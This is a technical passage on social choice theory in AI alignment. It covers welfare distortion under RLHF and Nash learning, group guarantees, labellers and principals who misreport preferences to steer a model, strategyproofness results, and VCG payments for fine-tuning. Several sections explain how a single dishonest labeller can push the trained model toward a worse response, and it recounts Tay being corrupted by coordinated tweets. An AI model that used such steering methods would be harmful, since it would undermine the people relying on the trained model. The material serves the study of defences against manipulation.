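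Nash learning from human feedback looks for a maximal lottery instead. It treats training as a game between two models, in which a model scores when users prefer its response to the other's. Neither side has an advantage, so the equilibrium model wins at least half the time against any other model, including the one that maximises welfare. Its distortion is therefore at most c/s. With only two options, both methods choose whichever wins the majority of comparisons, so both would choose A in the purchasing example at β = 20.

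Developers usually also limit how far training moves the model from a reference model, typically the version before this stage of training. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is large if the new model often gives responses that the reference model rarely gives. The fair comparison for the trained model is then the best model within that limit.

The limit can make RLHF much worse. Suppose β is 5 and users value three responses as follows.

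| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Users prefer a to b 69 per cent of the time. Against c, however, a wins 4.2 per cent of comparisons and b wins 5.6 per cent, because the small group that likes b likes it a lot. If c appears in the comparison data 50 times as often as either of the others, the comparisons with c largely determine the fitted scores, and b scores higher than a. This does harm if the reference model almost never gives c and gives a and b about equally often. The limit then prevents the model from learning to give c, so the choice is between a and b. RLHF moves the model to b, which is worth 3.8 times less than a. Nash learning compares a and b directly and chooses a.

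Gölz and colleagues build on this kind of case to show that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently, the distortion can exceed any limit even at a fixed β. The guarantee for Nash learning stays at c/s in all these cases.

Later work is more favourable to RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the reference model gives. If both responses in each comparison come from the reference model, a version of RLHF that truncates extreme reward scores before training has distortion that grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. With a mismatch, this version's distortion in a representative case grows roughly as β times the logarithm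 of the largest ratio between the probabilities of a response under the two distributions. Developers can therefore avoid much of the danger by collecting comparisons between responses from the reference model.

The same problem affects AI leaderboards. Chatbot Arena asks users to choose between the answers of two anonymous models and ranks the models with a single Bradley-Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model could therefore be considerably less useful, on average, than a lower-ranked one. Chatbot Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns them because the ranking can depend heavily on which models are compared.

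### Guarantees for groups of users

A high average can hide large losses for some users. If the assistant knows something about its users, it can give them different responses, which may work better than giving everyone the same one. For example, suppose half of all users assign value 1 to response a and 0 to response b, and the other half do the reverse. Any fixed lottery between a and b then yields an average of ½, but an assistant that knows which response each user values can achieve an average of 1.

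*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the welfare bound to groups such as older users, parents and experts. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning on each one. But an older expert with children belongs to all three groups and can receive only one lottery over responses. With K groups, treating every combination of memberships as its own group can mean solving up to 2^K problems, each with little data.

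Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one lottery per group. When a user arrives, the method combines the lotteries of the user's groups into a weighted mix and collects one comparison from the user. It then shifts each of those groups' lotteries towards responses that did well, and gives more weight to groups whose lotteries did better than the mix. The final model averages the mixes from all rounds of training.

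Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no fixed lottery beats this model by more than a small margin in comparisons averaged over any of the groups. The chord-and-tangent inequality then applies to every group, so each gets at least s/c of the welfare it would get from the best fixed lottery chosen for that group alone, minus an error that shrinks as data accumulate.

The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. Suppose β is 4.6 and a group's members would average 0.80 if each received their own favourite, and 0.75 under the best common lottery. The 0.05 difference measures their disagreement plus any loss from the limit on distance. With enough data, GLHF falls short of 0.75 by at most (c/s − 1) × 0.05, or about 0.07, so its distortion for this group is at most 1.10 instead of 2.35.

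The amount of data needed depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. With four responses, six groups, a limit of 0.5 on the KL divergence and 95 per cent confidence, the published formula requires about a million comparisons to reduce the error in the winning margin (wins minus losses) to 0.1 for a group that makes up a fifth of all users. At β = 4, that error lowers the group's welfare by at most a further 0.05. A group half as large needs about twice as many comparisons, but going from six groups to twelve adds only about 14 per cent. These figures assume that the method compares a response it would currently give with a randomly chosen alternative. If it picks both at random, it needs about twice as many comparisons.

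In practice the method seems to need far less data. Brodkey and colleagues tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, a sample too small for the formula to guarantee anything useful to a group of that size. They treated the rescaled ratings as utilities and gave the learning methods only one simulated comparison per person. One of the six overlapping groups contained everyone, and the others were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The limit on distance meant that no coffee could receive more than about 73 per cent of the probability.

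| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 |
| Equal chance of each coffee, no learning | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Learning one lottery for everybody raised average welfare but hurt several groups, so it did worse for the worst-off group than no learning. Knowing the groups removed this harm, but the gain over giving each coffee an equal chance was small.

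Except for ties, the comparisons in this table always followed the ratings, which corresponds to an infinite β. The theoretical bound is also infinite at that β, so these results don't test it. With simulated mistakes at β = 4, the figures were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning, both well below the bound of 2.07. Brodkey and colleagues call the study exploratory. They chose the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, which may favour a method that uses groups. A second experiment gave similar results, 1.07 against 1.36, but its "users" were personas played by a language model, and they rated six explanations of why the sky is blue.

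GLHF can help only if the agent can give different principals different things. An assistant that drafts a separate report for each department meets this condition. If the assistant must choose a single supplier for all three departments, only the bound for the whole population applies.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The bound requires everyone to choose with the same sharpness. Suppose β is 5 for departments 1 and 2, but department 3 leaves its comparisons to a distracted colleague whose β is 1. The share of A, the worse supplier, then rises from 42 to just over 50 per cent, so A wins even though nobody's utilities have changed. If β varies between principals, the proof still works with the steepest tangent and the flattest chord, but the bound is looser. It is about 5.4 when β ranges from 1 to 5, compared with 2.53 when everyone's β is 5. The worst case occurs when a minority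 that cares a great deal chooses carelessly and the majority chooses carefully between options it hardly values.

Assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 limits how much any one person can have at stake. Choices depend only on β multiplied by a difference in utility, so a larger stake has the same effect on the bound as a larger β. If the highest stakes are ten times what the developer assumed, rescaling utilities to fit between 0 and 1 turns an assumed β of 1 into 10, and the bound rises from 1.08 to 5.

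The ratio also depends on which response is assigned zero utility. In the 20 per cent example, the best option was worth 0.20 and the others 0.08. The same comparisons could come from people with a β of 10 whose utilities all lie between ½ and 1. The averages would then be 0.60 and 0.54, and the ratio would fall from 2.48 to 1.11. The ratio therefore means little until the developer decides which response has zero utility. If some responses do harm and have negative utility, the bound doesn't apply.

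Asking each user for two comparisons can distinguish populations that otherwise look identical. In the 20 per cent example, suppose each user compares a with b and then a with c, and that mistakes in the two answers are independent. If a is the best option, about 31 per cent of users choose it both times, because the minority nearly always does. If b is the best option, only 25 per cent choose a both times. Halpern and colleagues report similar results for more general models, in which asking each person for two comparisons, or for the best of three responses, can reveal the mix of preferences in a population. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

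But the usual methods don't use this information. Gölz and colleagues consider rules that give a probability of at most 1/m to any option that loses to every other by majority. They prove that their lower bound still holds for all such rules when each user makes several comparisons. Both Borda and maximal lotteries satisfy this condition. It seems sensible, but it prevents them from choosing an option that a minority values highly and everyone else mildly dislikes, even when that option is best on average.

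Knowing who gave which answer can also help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) examines methods that, like DPO, train a model directly on comparisons. Even minimal information about users' types improves results substantially, and with full feedback from every type the model can converge on the best policy. However, no direct training objective both converges on that policy and uses data efficiently.

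Finally, the bound concerns one fixed prompt with a known list of responses. A real reward model has to score new responses to new prompts with a single set of parameters, so improving its fit in one place can worsen it elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a reward model that adds up weighted features can give a response a lower score than an alternative even if every user prefers that response. They also show that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-duplicates. If the candidate list contains many paraphrases of one answer, the other answers are compared with that answer more often, and their scores can change even though nobody's preferences have changed.

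## Principals who misreport their preferences

The guarantees for comparisons assume that principals answer honestly, even if they sometimes make mistakes. A single principal has an incentive to be honest. In an assistance game, a standard model of this case, the person knows their own payoffs, the agent doesn't, and both try to maximise those payoffs, so the person gains more when the agent understands them better.

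Fickinger and colleagues extend the model to several people. In a multi-principal assistance game, each principal has private payoffs and the agent tries to maximise their sum. Unless the principals all want the same thing, the agent's goal differs from theirs, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. A principal may gain by misrepresenting its preferences to the agent.

### The gain from exaggerating

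In the purchasing example, if the assistant adds up the departments' scores, which range from 0 to 1, department 1 can get supplier A chosen by reporting 1 for A and 0 for B. The department gains 0.1, while the group loses 0.8.

Department 1 doesn't need to know the other scores to do this, because with two options, any department that overstates the difference can only help the supplier it prefers. If every department exaggerates as much as it can, the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, as in a vote, so the assistant learns no more from scores than from ballots.

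In pairwise comparisons, a department can exaggerate without choosing the supplier it likes less. At β = 5, honest answers give A 42 per cent of the choices. If department 1 always picks A, that share rises to 54 per cent and A wins. The assistant can't easily distinguish a department that exaggerates in this way from one that answers carefully.

Exaggeration can also leave everyone worse off. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, principal 1 values options a, b and c at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and principal 2 values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The compromise b has the highest total value, 0.8, although it is neither principal's favourite. Suppose the agent adds up reported utilities, and a principal who exaggerates reports 1 for its favourite and 0 for the rest. The table entries show the gains of principal 1 and principal 2.

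| | Principal 2 is honest | Principal 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 is honest | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.6 |
| Principal 1 exaggerates | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Each principal does better by exaggerating, whether or not the other does. If both exaggerate, a and c tie, the agent flips a coin, and welfare falls to 0.6.

### What voting theory rules out

With two options, a majority vote removes the incentive to lie, since nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. With three options, a department can gain by lying. Suppose department 1 values A at 0.5, B at 0.4 and a new supplier C at 0.1, while one of the other two departments votes for B and the other for C. If department 1 votes honestly for A, the result is a three-way tie, which is worth ⅓ to it on average if the assistant breaks the tie at random. If it votes for B instead, B wins, which is worth 0.4.

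Principals can manipulate the Borda rule with a different lie, by ranking a strong rival below options they like less. Suppose departments 1 and 2 rank four suppliers in the order A, B, C, D, and department 3 ranks them B, A, C, D. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, A beats B by 8 to 7. If department 3 moves A to the bottom of its ranking, A drops to 6 points and B wins. RLHF ranks responses much as Borda does, so a person who compares responses can do the same by marking a strong rival as worse than poor responses.

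Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a rule without chance or payments must be dictatorial if it is strategyproof, provided that at least three options can win and principals may rank the options in any order. A rule is strategyproof if no principal can ever gain by misreporting, and dictatorial if the favourite of one fixed principal always wins. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) note in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that the theorem also holds for rules that ask for scores.

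More rules are strategyproof when chance is allowed. In 1977 Gibbard showed that every strategyproof lottery that depends only on rankings is a random mixture of duple and unilateral rules. A duple rule can pick only from two options fixed in advance, as in a majority vote between A and B that ignores C and D. A unilateral rule depends only on the ballot of one fixed principal, but it need not be dictatorial. For instance, it might pick one of department 1's top two suppliers by coin flip.

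Gibbard's 1978 theorem gives a similar result for procedures in which people do something other than submit a ranking, as long as each person has a finite number of possible actions. It applies to actions that remain a person's best choice when their utilities change slightly. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that it doesn't cover lotteries based on exact scores, because the number of possible scores is infinite. When they wrote, nobody had fully described the strategyproof lotteries of that kind.

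### Demonstrations as votes

When an agent learns by watching its principals, their behaviour can act as a vote. In the simplest case that Fickinger and colleagues describe, each principal votes by picking one option from a list. More generally, each principal demonstrates a sequence of actions, and the agent uses all the demonstrations to choose its own sequence, possibly at random. If the number of possible sequences is finite, Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies, and mixtures of duple and unilateral rules are the only methods under which each principal has a demonstration that is best whatever the others show. This result no longer holds if principals care enough about the direct consequences of their demonstrations.

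Fickinger and colleagues also work out how a principal would manipulate a common learning method called feature matching. The agent describes behaviour by features, such as how often it visits a place or buys from a supplier. It pools the demonstrations and looks for the reward function that makes them most likely. Under that reward function, the agent's expected features equal the average features of the demonstrations.

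Suppose two departments each place ten sample orders, and the only feature is how many go to a local supplier. Department 1 wants 3 local orders in 10 and department 2 wants 6. If both demonstrate honestly, the assistant places 4.5 on average. But if department 2 knows that department 1 will show 3, it can show 9, which brings the average to 6. In general, a principal gets the average it wants by demonstrating

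k × (its own ideal features) − (the sum of the other principals' features).

The formula may give a number that a department cannot demonstrate. If department 1 responds to the 9, the formula gives −3 local orders, and the closest it can show is 0. Department 2 then wants to show 12 but can only show 10. Neither department can now do better by changing its demonstration, and the assistant places 5 local orders. It would place the same number for any two departments with ideals on opposite sides of 5, so the demonstrations no longer reveal those ideals.

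With many features, finding the closest possible demonstration is a least-squares problem. The principal chooses the probability of being in each situation and taking each action at each step, so as to minimise the squared distance from the target features. These probabilities must be consistent from one step to the next, which gives linear constraints. A computer can solve this problem in time that grows only polynomially with the number of situations, so manipulation is not too hard to compute, as researchers had hoped it might be. The principal must still know or guess the other demonstrations, since they appear in the formula. Fickinger and colleagues call the solution an approximate best response because it uses closeness in features as a proxy for the principal's real payoff.

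Fickinger and colleagues tested the method with two simulated people on a 5-by-6 grid, with three features and 40-step demonstrations. They report that the solver took very little time. Person 2 valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When person 1 cared only about the first feature, person 2 did best by demonstrating honestly. When person 1 cared only about the third, person 2 did better with a different demonstration, even counting the reward person 2 earned while demonstrating. The test shows that a person can benefit from manipulation, but two simulated cases can't show how often this happens.

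### One dishonest labeller

In RLHF, the labellers who compare responses are also principals if they care how the trained model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who each answer a fixed set of comparisons. An honest labeller's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with their true utilities, while a strategic labeller answers as if they had different utilities.

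Two methods designed for labellers with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the welfare of the worst-off labeller. Suppose response a is worth ½ to each of two labellers, while b is worth ¾ to labeller 1 and ⅜ to labeller 2. The method should choose a. But if labeller 1 pretends that a is worth nothing to them, b appears better for the worst-off labeller, so the method chooses b and labeller 1 gets ¾ instead of ½.

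The other method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each labeller's utilities and maximises a cautious estimate of their total. It estimates how much weight each labeller gives to each feature of a response, up to a maximum of 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single labeller destroys almost all the welfare. Here is a version with ten labellers.

Nine labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1/9 each, and the tenth cares only about friendliness. Response a is accurate and worth about 1 in total to the nine. Response b is inaccurate and very slightly friendly, which is worth 0.01 to the tenth labeller. It is also full of emojis, which nobody cares about. The tenth labeller claims to care only about emojis, with the full weight of 1. The reported total for b is then just above that for a (0.99995 against 0.99990), so the method chooses b. Welfare falls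 from about 1 to 0.01, and the tenth labeller gains only 0.01 by lying.

The lie works because the nine honest labellers each give accuracy little weight. If each gave it a weight of 1, response a would win by about 9 to 1 despite the lie.

When utilities and reports are between 0 and 1 and the agent picks the option with the highest reported total, one principal's profitable lie causes a total regret of at most 1, and an average regret of at most 1/k. The liar can claim to gain at most 1 from switching to another option, so the agent switches only if the other principals together lose no more than 1, and the liar doesn't lose from a profitable lie. The total regret in the purchasing example was 0.8. Among 10,000 labellers, one who lies profitably can lower average welfare by at most 0.0001, though many who lie in the same direction can do much more harm.

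### The cost of strategyproofness

A developer could insist on a method that gives labellers no reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any such method has a worst-case regret of at least (k − 1)/k in average welfare if nobody values any response above 1. In the worst case, it also achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. For three labellers, these bounds are two-thirds and one-third. For 100 labellers, they are 0.99 and 1 per cent. More data doesn't help, because the loss arises even if the method learns every reported preference perfectly.

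The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. For any election with k voters and at least four options, each option is treated as a possible response to a single prompt. Each voter is treated as a labeller who values their first choice at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost 0. The voting rule picks whichever response the training method would pick, so if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences, no voter can either. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that doesn't use chance must then be dictatorial or have at most two options that can ever win.

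Suppose first that labeller 1 is the dictator. The bad case occurs when labeller 1 ranks a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. With three labellers, the values might be as follows.

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Labeller 2 | almost 0 | 1 |
| Labeller 3 | almost 0 | 1 |
| Total | about 1 | 2.99 |

The dictator gets a, whose total value is about a third of b's. With k labellers, the fraction is about 1/k, and it can't be much lower in elections of this kind because the dictator always receives 1 and the best possible total is k.

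A rule under which only two options can ever win can be even worse than a dictatorship. If all labellers rank two other options at the top, both possible winners are worth almost nothing to anyone.

### When the bound applies

Payments could change the result. In VCG contracts for common agency, charges that depend on the other principals' reports can make honesty compatible with the efficient choice in some settings. Assuming no payments is reasonable for RLHF, since labellers don't usually pay for influence over a model, but departments with budgets might.

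In the version of their proof that covers lotteries, Kleine Buening and colleagues treat every strategyproof lottery as a mixture of dictatorships and duples, but Gibbard's theorem allows all unilateral rules, not only dictatorships. In their test case, each of k labellers has a private favourite, and everyone ranks the same shared option second. A dictatorship picks a private favourite worth about 1, while the shared option is worth about k. But a rule that draws a labeller at random and then flips a coin between that labeller's top two options is also strategyproof, and it picks the shared option half the time. With 100 labellers, this rule attains about half of the best welfare, compared with about 1 per cent for a dictatorship.

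With a harder test case, the argument also works for lotteries that depend only on rankings. In this case, the shared option has a rank that the rule seldom picks, and each labeller ranks private favourites above it. As the number of options grows, the guaranteed fraction again falls to about 1/k or less, but this requires many more options than labellers.

With few options, the bound doesn't hold for lotteries. Picking one of ten options at random is strategyproof, and it attains at least a tenth of the best welfare however many principals there are. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen find much better guarantees for three options when each principal's worst option is scored 0 and best option 1. With many principals, the best strategyproof lottery based on rankings guarantees between 61.6 and 64.1 per cent of the best welfare, and one that also uses scores guarantees more than 66 per cent. But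 with enough principals, the guarantee from rankings shrinks at least as fast as m^(−2/3), where m is the number of options. The bound therefore matters much less for a company choosing among three suppliers than for a developer whose model can give a vast number of different responses.

The proof also requires that labellers might rank the responses in any order, which it ensures by giving every response its own feature. Real responses share features such as length or politeness, which rules out some rankings. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that additional strategyproof methods exist if utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. They treat a model's use as a series of choices between two responses and add up each person's gains across these choices. The agent can then settle each choice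 by a separate vote. A vote on one choice doesn't affect the others, so nobody gains by voting against the response they prefer.

Ordinary RLHF can belong to this class. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if labellers always choose the response they prefer, and the training comparisons match those the model will face, the trained model gives each person the same average welfare as they would get if a randomly drawn labeller made each choice. Labellers then have no reason to lie. This result is compatible with those of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study methods that estimate how much each labeller cares and then pick the response with the highest total. It also doesn't cover the Borda example, in which the agent always picks the top-scoring option.

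The drawback of drawing labellers at random is that strong preferences count no more than weak ones. If a small group cares a great deal and a large majority leans slightly the other way, this method can lose almost all the welfare, measured as the gain over choosing between the responses at random. In four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that drawing each participant with equal probability lost only a limited share of the best welfare. They inferred the utilities from people's choices with a linear model, so this finding depends on how well that model captures the strength of preferences.

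### Do principals know enough to manipulate?

One could object that all this assumes unusually well-informed principals. To use the formula for manipulating feature matching, a principal must know the other demonstrations. The labeller who claimed to love emojis had to know that the others cared only weakly about accuracy and that the method would choose between those two responses.

Department 1 gained by voting for B in the three-way vote because it knew that the other votes would go to B and C. If it thinks that each of the other votes is equally likely to go to any supplier, it does better to vote honestly, because voting for A is worth 0.41 to it on average and voting for B only 0.36. Some principals have no reason to lie in this vote even if they know how the others will vote. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that if each principal's three utilities add up to 1, a third of all possible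 sets of utilities allow manipulation. In these sets, the second choice is worth more than ⅓, so the principal prefers it to a three-way tie.

Another reply is that a method may be good enough if principals can gain little by lying. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes strict strategyproofness as typically too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

But with two options, a principal can exaggerate safely without knowing anything about the others. In a small organisation, principals may also be able to guess one another's scores, as three departments that have shared a budget for years probably can. The 1/k limit on the damage from one lie is weakest in such small groups. Among thousands of anonymous labellers, each person knows less and can do less harm, but they may still exaggerate in the same direction without coordinating.

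There is little direct evidence on how often people misreport their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues simulated their principals, and the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues are mathematical. The best-known real case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn conversation from tweets. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments, without having to calculate which messages to send. Fickinger and colleagues attribute the pranksters' success partly to extreme messages, which resemble exaggerated scores, and partly to the number of messages. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 would have reduced the effect of extreme messages, but the pranksters could still have gained influence by sending more messages. Tay is weak evidence of misreporting, however, because the pranksters may have wanted offensive replies.

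## Ways to obtain honest reports

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that no money changes hands, that a false report carries no penalty in itself, that the rule doesn't use chance, and that principals may rank the options in any order. A designer who drops one of these assumptions can get honest reports without making one principal a dictator, though each way of doing so has its own drawback.

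### Charging for influence

The VCG rule asks each principal for its utilities, picks the option with the highest reported total and charges each principal for the loss its report causes the others:

payment = (the others' best reported total if the rule ignores this principal) − (the others' reported total for the option chosen).

In the purchasing example, supplier B wins when the departments report honest scores. Without department 3, the other two would get A, which is worth 1.0 to them. B is worth 0.8 to them, so department 3 pays the difference of 0.2. Departments 1 and 2 pay nothing, because B would still win if either one were left out.

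If department 1 exaggerates as in the earlier example, A wins. The other two departments then get 0.5 in total instead of 1.4, so department 1 pays 0.9 for a gain of 0.1. Honesty is best for the same reason as in the VCG contracts for common agency. Apart from an amount it can't influence, a principal's net gain equals the total that the rule maximises if the principal reports honestly. Those contracts also had to cover the provider's costs and motivate its effort, but here the assistant only has to buy what the rule selects.

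The rule assumes that money is worth the same to everyone. If €10,000 is worth 0.1 to departments 1 and 2, they would together pay €20,000 to get A. Suppose department 3 would suffer as much from A as before but has a much smaller budget and would pay only €10,000 to avoid it. The rule then picks A even though nobody lied. Fickinger and colleagues raise the same concern about voting systems in which people pay to express strong preferences. Giving each department an equal budget of points would help only if departments could spend unused points on something else they value. Otherwise they could again exaggerate without giving anything up.

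Collusion also defeats the rule. If departments 1 and 2 both report 1 for A and 0 for B, A wins 2 to 1. Neither pays anything, because without its report A and B would tie. Each gains 0.1 while department 3 loses 1. They don't need a binding agreement, since neither can gain by reporting honestly while the other lies. A department that registered twice could do the same on its own.

Finally, the 0.2 has to go to someone outside the group of departments. If the company divided it equally among them, department 1 could profit by exaggerating its preference for A to just below the level at which A would win. Department 3 would then pay almost 1, and department 1's share would rise from 0.07 to about 0.33. The departments therefore keep only 1.6 of the 1.8, as in the truthful equilibrium of common agency. Head office is a better recipient than the assistant's provider, which would profit from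 disagreement among its customers.

### Payments for training a shared model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the VCG rule to a provider that trains one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. Each group reports its size and a score for every response. The provider maximises the total value to all members, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. For example, if a group values every response above zero but prefers some to others, it gains by understating the value of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report.

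The penalty makes training shift the probabilities of responses instead of selecting a single one. Suppose a model recommends suppliers A and B equally often before training, the departments have their usual utilities, and the penalty is the KL divergence with a weight of 1. Training on honest reports raises the probability of B to 69 per cent. If department 1 instead reports a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B, the probability of B is 48 per cent. This misreport increases department 1's utility from the recommendation by about 0.02, but raises its payment from 0.001 to 0.12.

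Sun and colleagues prove that under these payments each group does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly, and that no honest group loses by taking part. With a KL penalty, any other payments that make honesty optimal can differ from these only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The proof assumes that the objective is a sum across groups, so it doesn't cover the welfare of the worst-off group or Nash welfare.

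Calculating the payments takes a lot of compute because the provider has to retrain the model without each group. It could instead use versions saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. It could also stop the additional runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may require the provider to pay some groups. If every score the provider uses is within ε of the reported one, a group can gain at most 2ε per member by lying, so small measurement errors do limited harm.

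In one test with Llama 2, an open-weight model, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and another wanted humorous ones. In a second test, one group prioritized the quality of summaries and the other their faithfulness. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its differences from the other group got a model that suited it better, but it paid more than it gained. The payments therefore worked as intended on a real model, but the tests don't show how people would respond, because reward models stood in for the groups.

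People may find it hard to put a number on their preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes asking each participant to make K comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model to estimate that participant's costs, and calculating VCG payments from the estimates. In the main example, a grid operator pays households to change when they use electricity. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks roughly as 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. The same is true of the most an honest household can lose by taking part, and of the welfare loss per household.

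These guarantees require the planner to know β. A household whose β is twice the assumed value appears to have twice its true costs. The planner then asks too little of it and too much of the others, although everyone answered honestly.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also mentions older schemes, such as Bayesian truth serum, that pay people for honest subjective answers that can't be checked against an observable truth. Such payments may work for careless labellers, but they would work for a labeller who wants to steer the model only if that labeller valued the payment more than the influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment rules are often impractical.

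### Demonstrations with consequences

A department that teaches the assistant by placing real orders has to live with those orders. Fickinger and colleagues call a learning method "collegial" if the principals obtain a large enough part of their rewards through their own actions. Each principal then maximises

w × (value of its own demonstration) + (value of what the agent does later).

The demonstration weight w measures how much the principal cares about the direct consequences of its demonstration, so at w = 0 the demonstration is only a vote.

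Suppose a principal values C at 0.5, B at 0.4 and A at 0.1. If it honestly demonstrates C, the agent will later choose A, but if it demonstrates B, the agent will choose B. Let w be the weight of the demonstration period relative to the period in which the agent acts alone. Honesty then gives the principal 0.5w + 0.1 and lying gives it 0.4w + 0.4, so honesty is better once w exceeds 3. If all months matter equally, this requires more than three months of demonstrations for every month in which the agent buys on its own.

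The same comparison gives a general threshold. Let M be the most any option is worth, and let g be the smallest gap between a principal's favourite and an option it likes less. For a single choice, a principal that lies loses at least wg and gains at most M, so honesty is best once w exceeds M/g. If utilities are whole numbers, g is at least 1, so any w above M is enough. In the example, the formula gives 5 instead of 3 because it uses the maximum gain of 0.5, while the lie gains only 0.3.

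The threshold becomes very high when a principal's two best options are almost equally good. If they are exactly equal, the principal loses nothing by choosing between them strategically, whatever w is. For demonstrations with many steps, M and g have to refer to whole sequences of actions, which can raise the threshold further.

In their July 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues count demonstrations instead. Each principal chooses an option T times, and its most frequent choice becomes its vote in a single plurality decision. To fake a vote, a principal must choose the false option at least half the time. Honesty is therefore the best strategy when T exceeds 2M/g, which is 10 in the example.

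A smaller w still removes some incentives to lie. Fickinger and colleagues calculate this effect for plurality voting with three principals, three options and utilities that add up to 1, but their two papers give conflicting results. In the December 2020 paper, one third of all possible utilities allow manipulation at w = 0 and one ninth at w = 1, so two ninths allow manipulation by voting but not by demonstrating. In the July paper, that share is one ninth.

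To check this, let a ≥ b ≥ c be a principal's three utilities. At w = 0, as in the three-way vote described earlier, lying benefits the principal if b > ⅓, which is true of one third of possible utilities. At w = 1, lying also reduces the principal's utility by a − b during the demonstration, so it is beneficial only if 2b > a + ⅓, which is true of one ninth. The December figures are therefore correct, and the difference between them is two ninths. The July figure matches the one ninth that remains open to manipulation.

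In the simulated grid world, the strategic person became honest, and welfare rose significantly, when w exceeded about 100. This threshold isn't comparable with the 3 above, because the simulation weighed the demonstration's value against a squared distance between features rather than against the person's later payoff.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that pranksters would not have corrupted the chatbot Tay if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. But fear of colleagues' disapproval may also make people hide their preferences, whereas a department that receives the supplies it orders has a reason to order what it wants.

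Even honest demonstrations don't show how much each department cares, so an assistant that follows the majority still buys A. Demonstrations also prolong the time the group spends below the best attainable welfare, because each department buys what suits itself while it demonstrates.

### Drawing lots

Fickinger and colleagues also propose a procedure that learns each principal's full ranking. There are as many rounds as options, and in each round every principal picks an option, which the agent carries out only if that principal hasn't picked it before. A new pick earns the option 1 point in the first round, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on. After each round there is a small chance, adding up to ½ over all the rounds, that the agent stops and makes its final choice completely at random. If it never stops early, it draws an option with probability proportional to its points.

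Principals who prefer earlier rewards to later ones do best by picking options in order of preference. Picking a worse option first would delay the better one and shift probability in the final draw from the better option to the worse.

The procedure's distortion is of order √(m log m) if each principal's utilities add up to 1. Let W be the total value of the best option. If a principal ranks this option in place r, at least r options, including this one, are worth at least as much to that principal, so its value to them is at most 1/r. The principal gives it 1/r points, so its points from all principals add up to at least W. The k principals give out kHₘ points in total, where Hₘ = 1 + ½ + … + 1/m. The draw by points happens half the time, so it contributes at least W²/(2kHₘ) to expected welfare. The random choice contributes k/(2m). The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the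 square root of their product, so expected welfare is at least W/√(mHₘ).

| Number of options | Distortion at most | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 18% |
| 100 | 22.8 | 4.4% |

These guarantees don't depend on the number of principals. With 1,000 principals and 100 options, the procedure guarantees 4.4 per cent, which is above the 1/k limit of 0.1 per cent. This is possible because, for lotteries, the limit holds only when there are many more options than principals. With 100 principals, the procedure's guarantee falls below the 1/k limit of 1 per cent at about 1,300 options.

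Gibbard's theorem on lotteries also permits drawing an option by points. The theorem allows mixtures of unilateral rules, and *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences* (2013) specifies that the weights of the mixture must not depend on the reports. Drawing by points is such a mixture because it is the same as drawing one principal at random and then one place in that principal's ranking, with higher places more likely.

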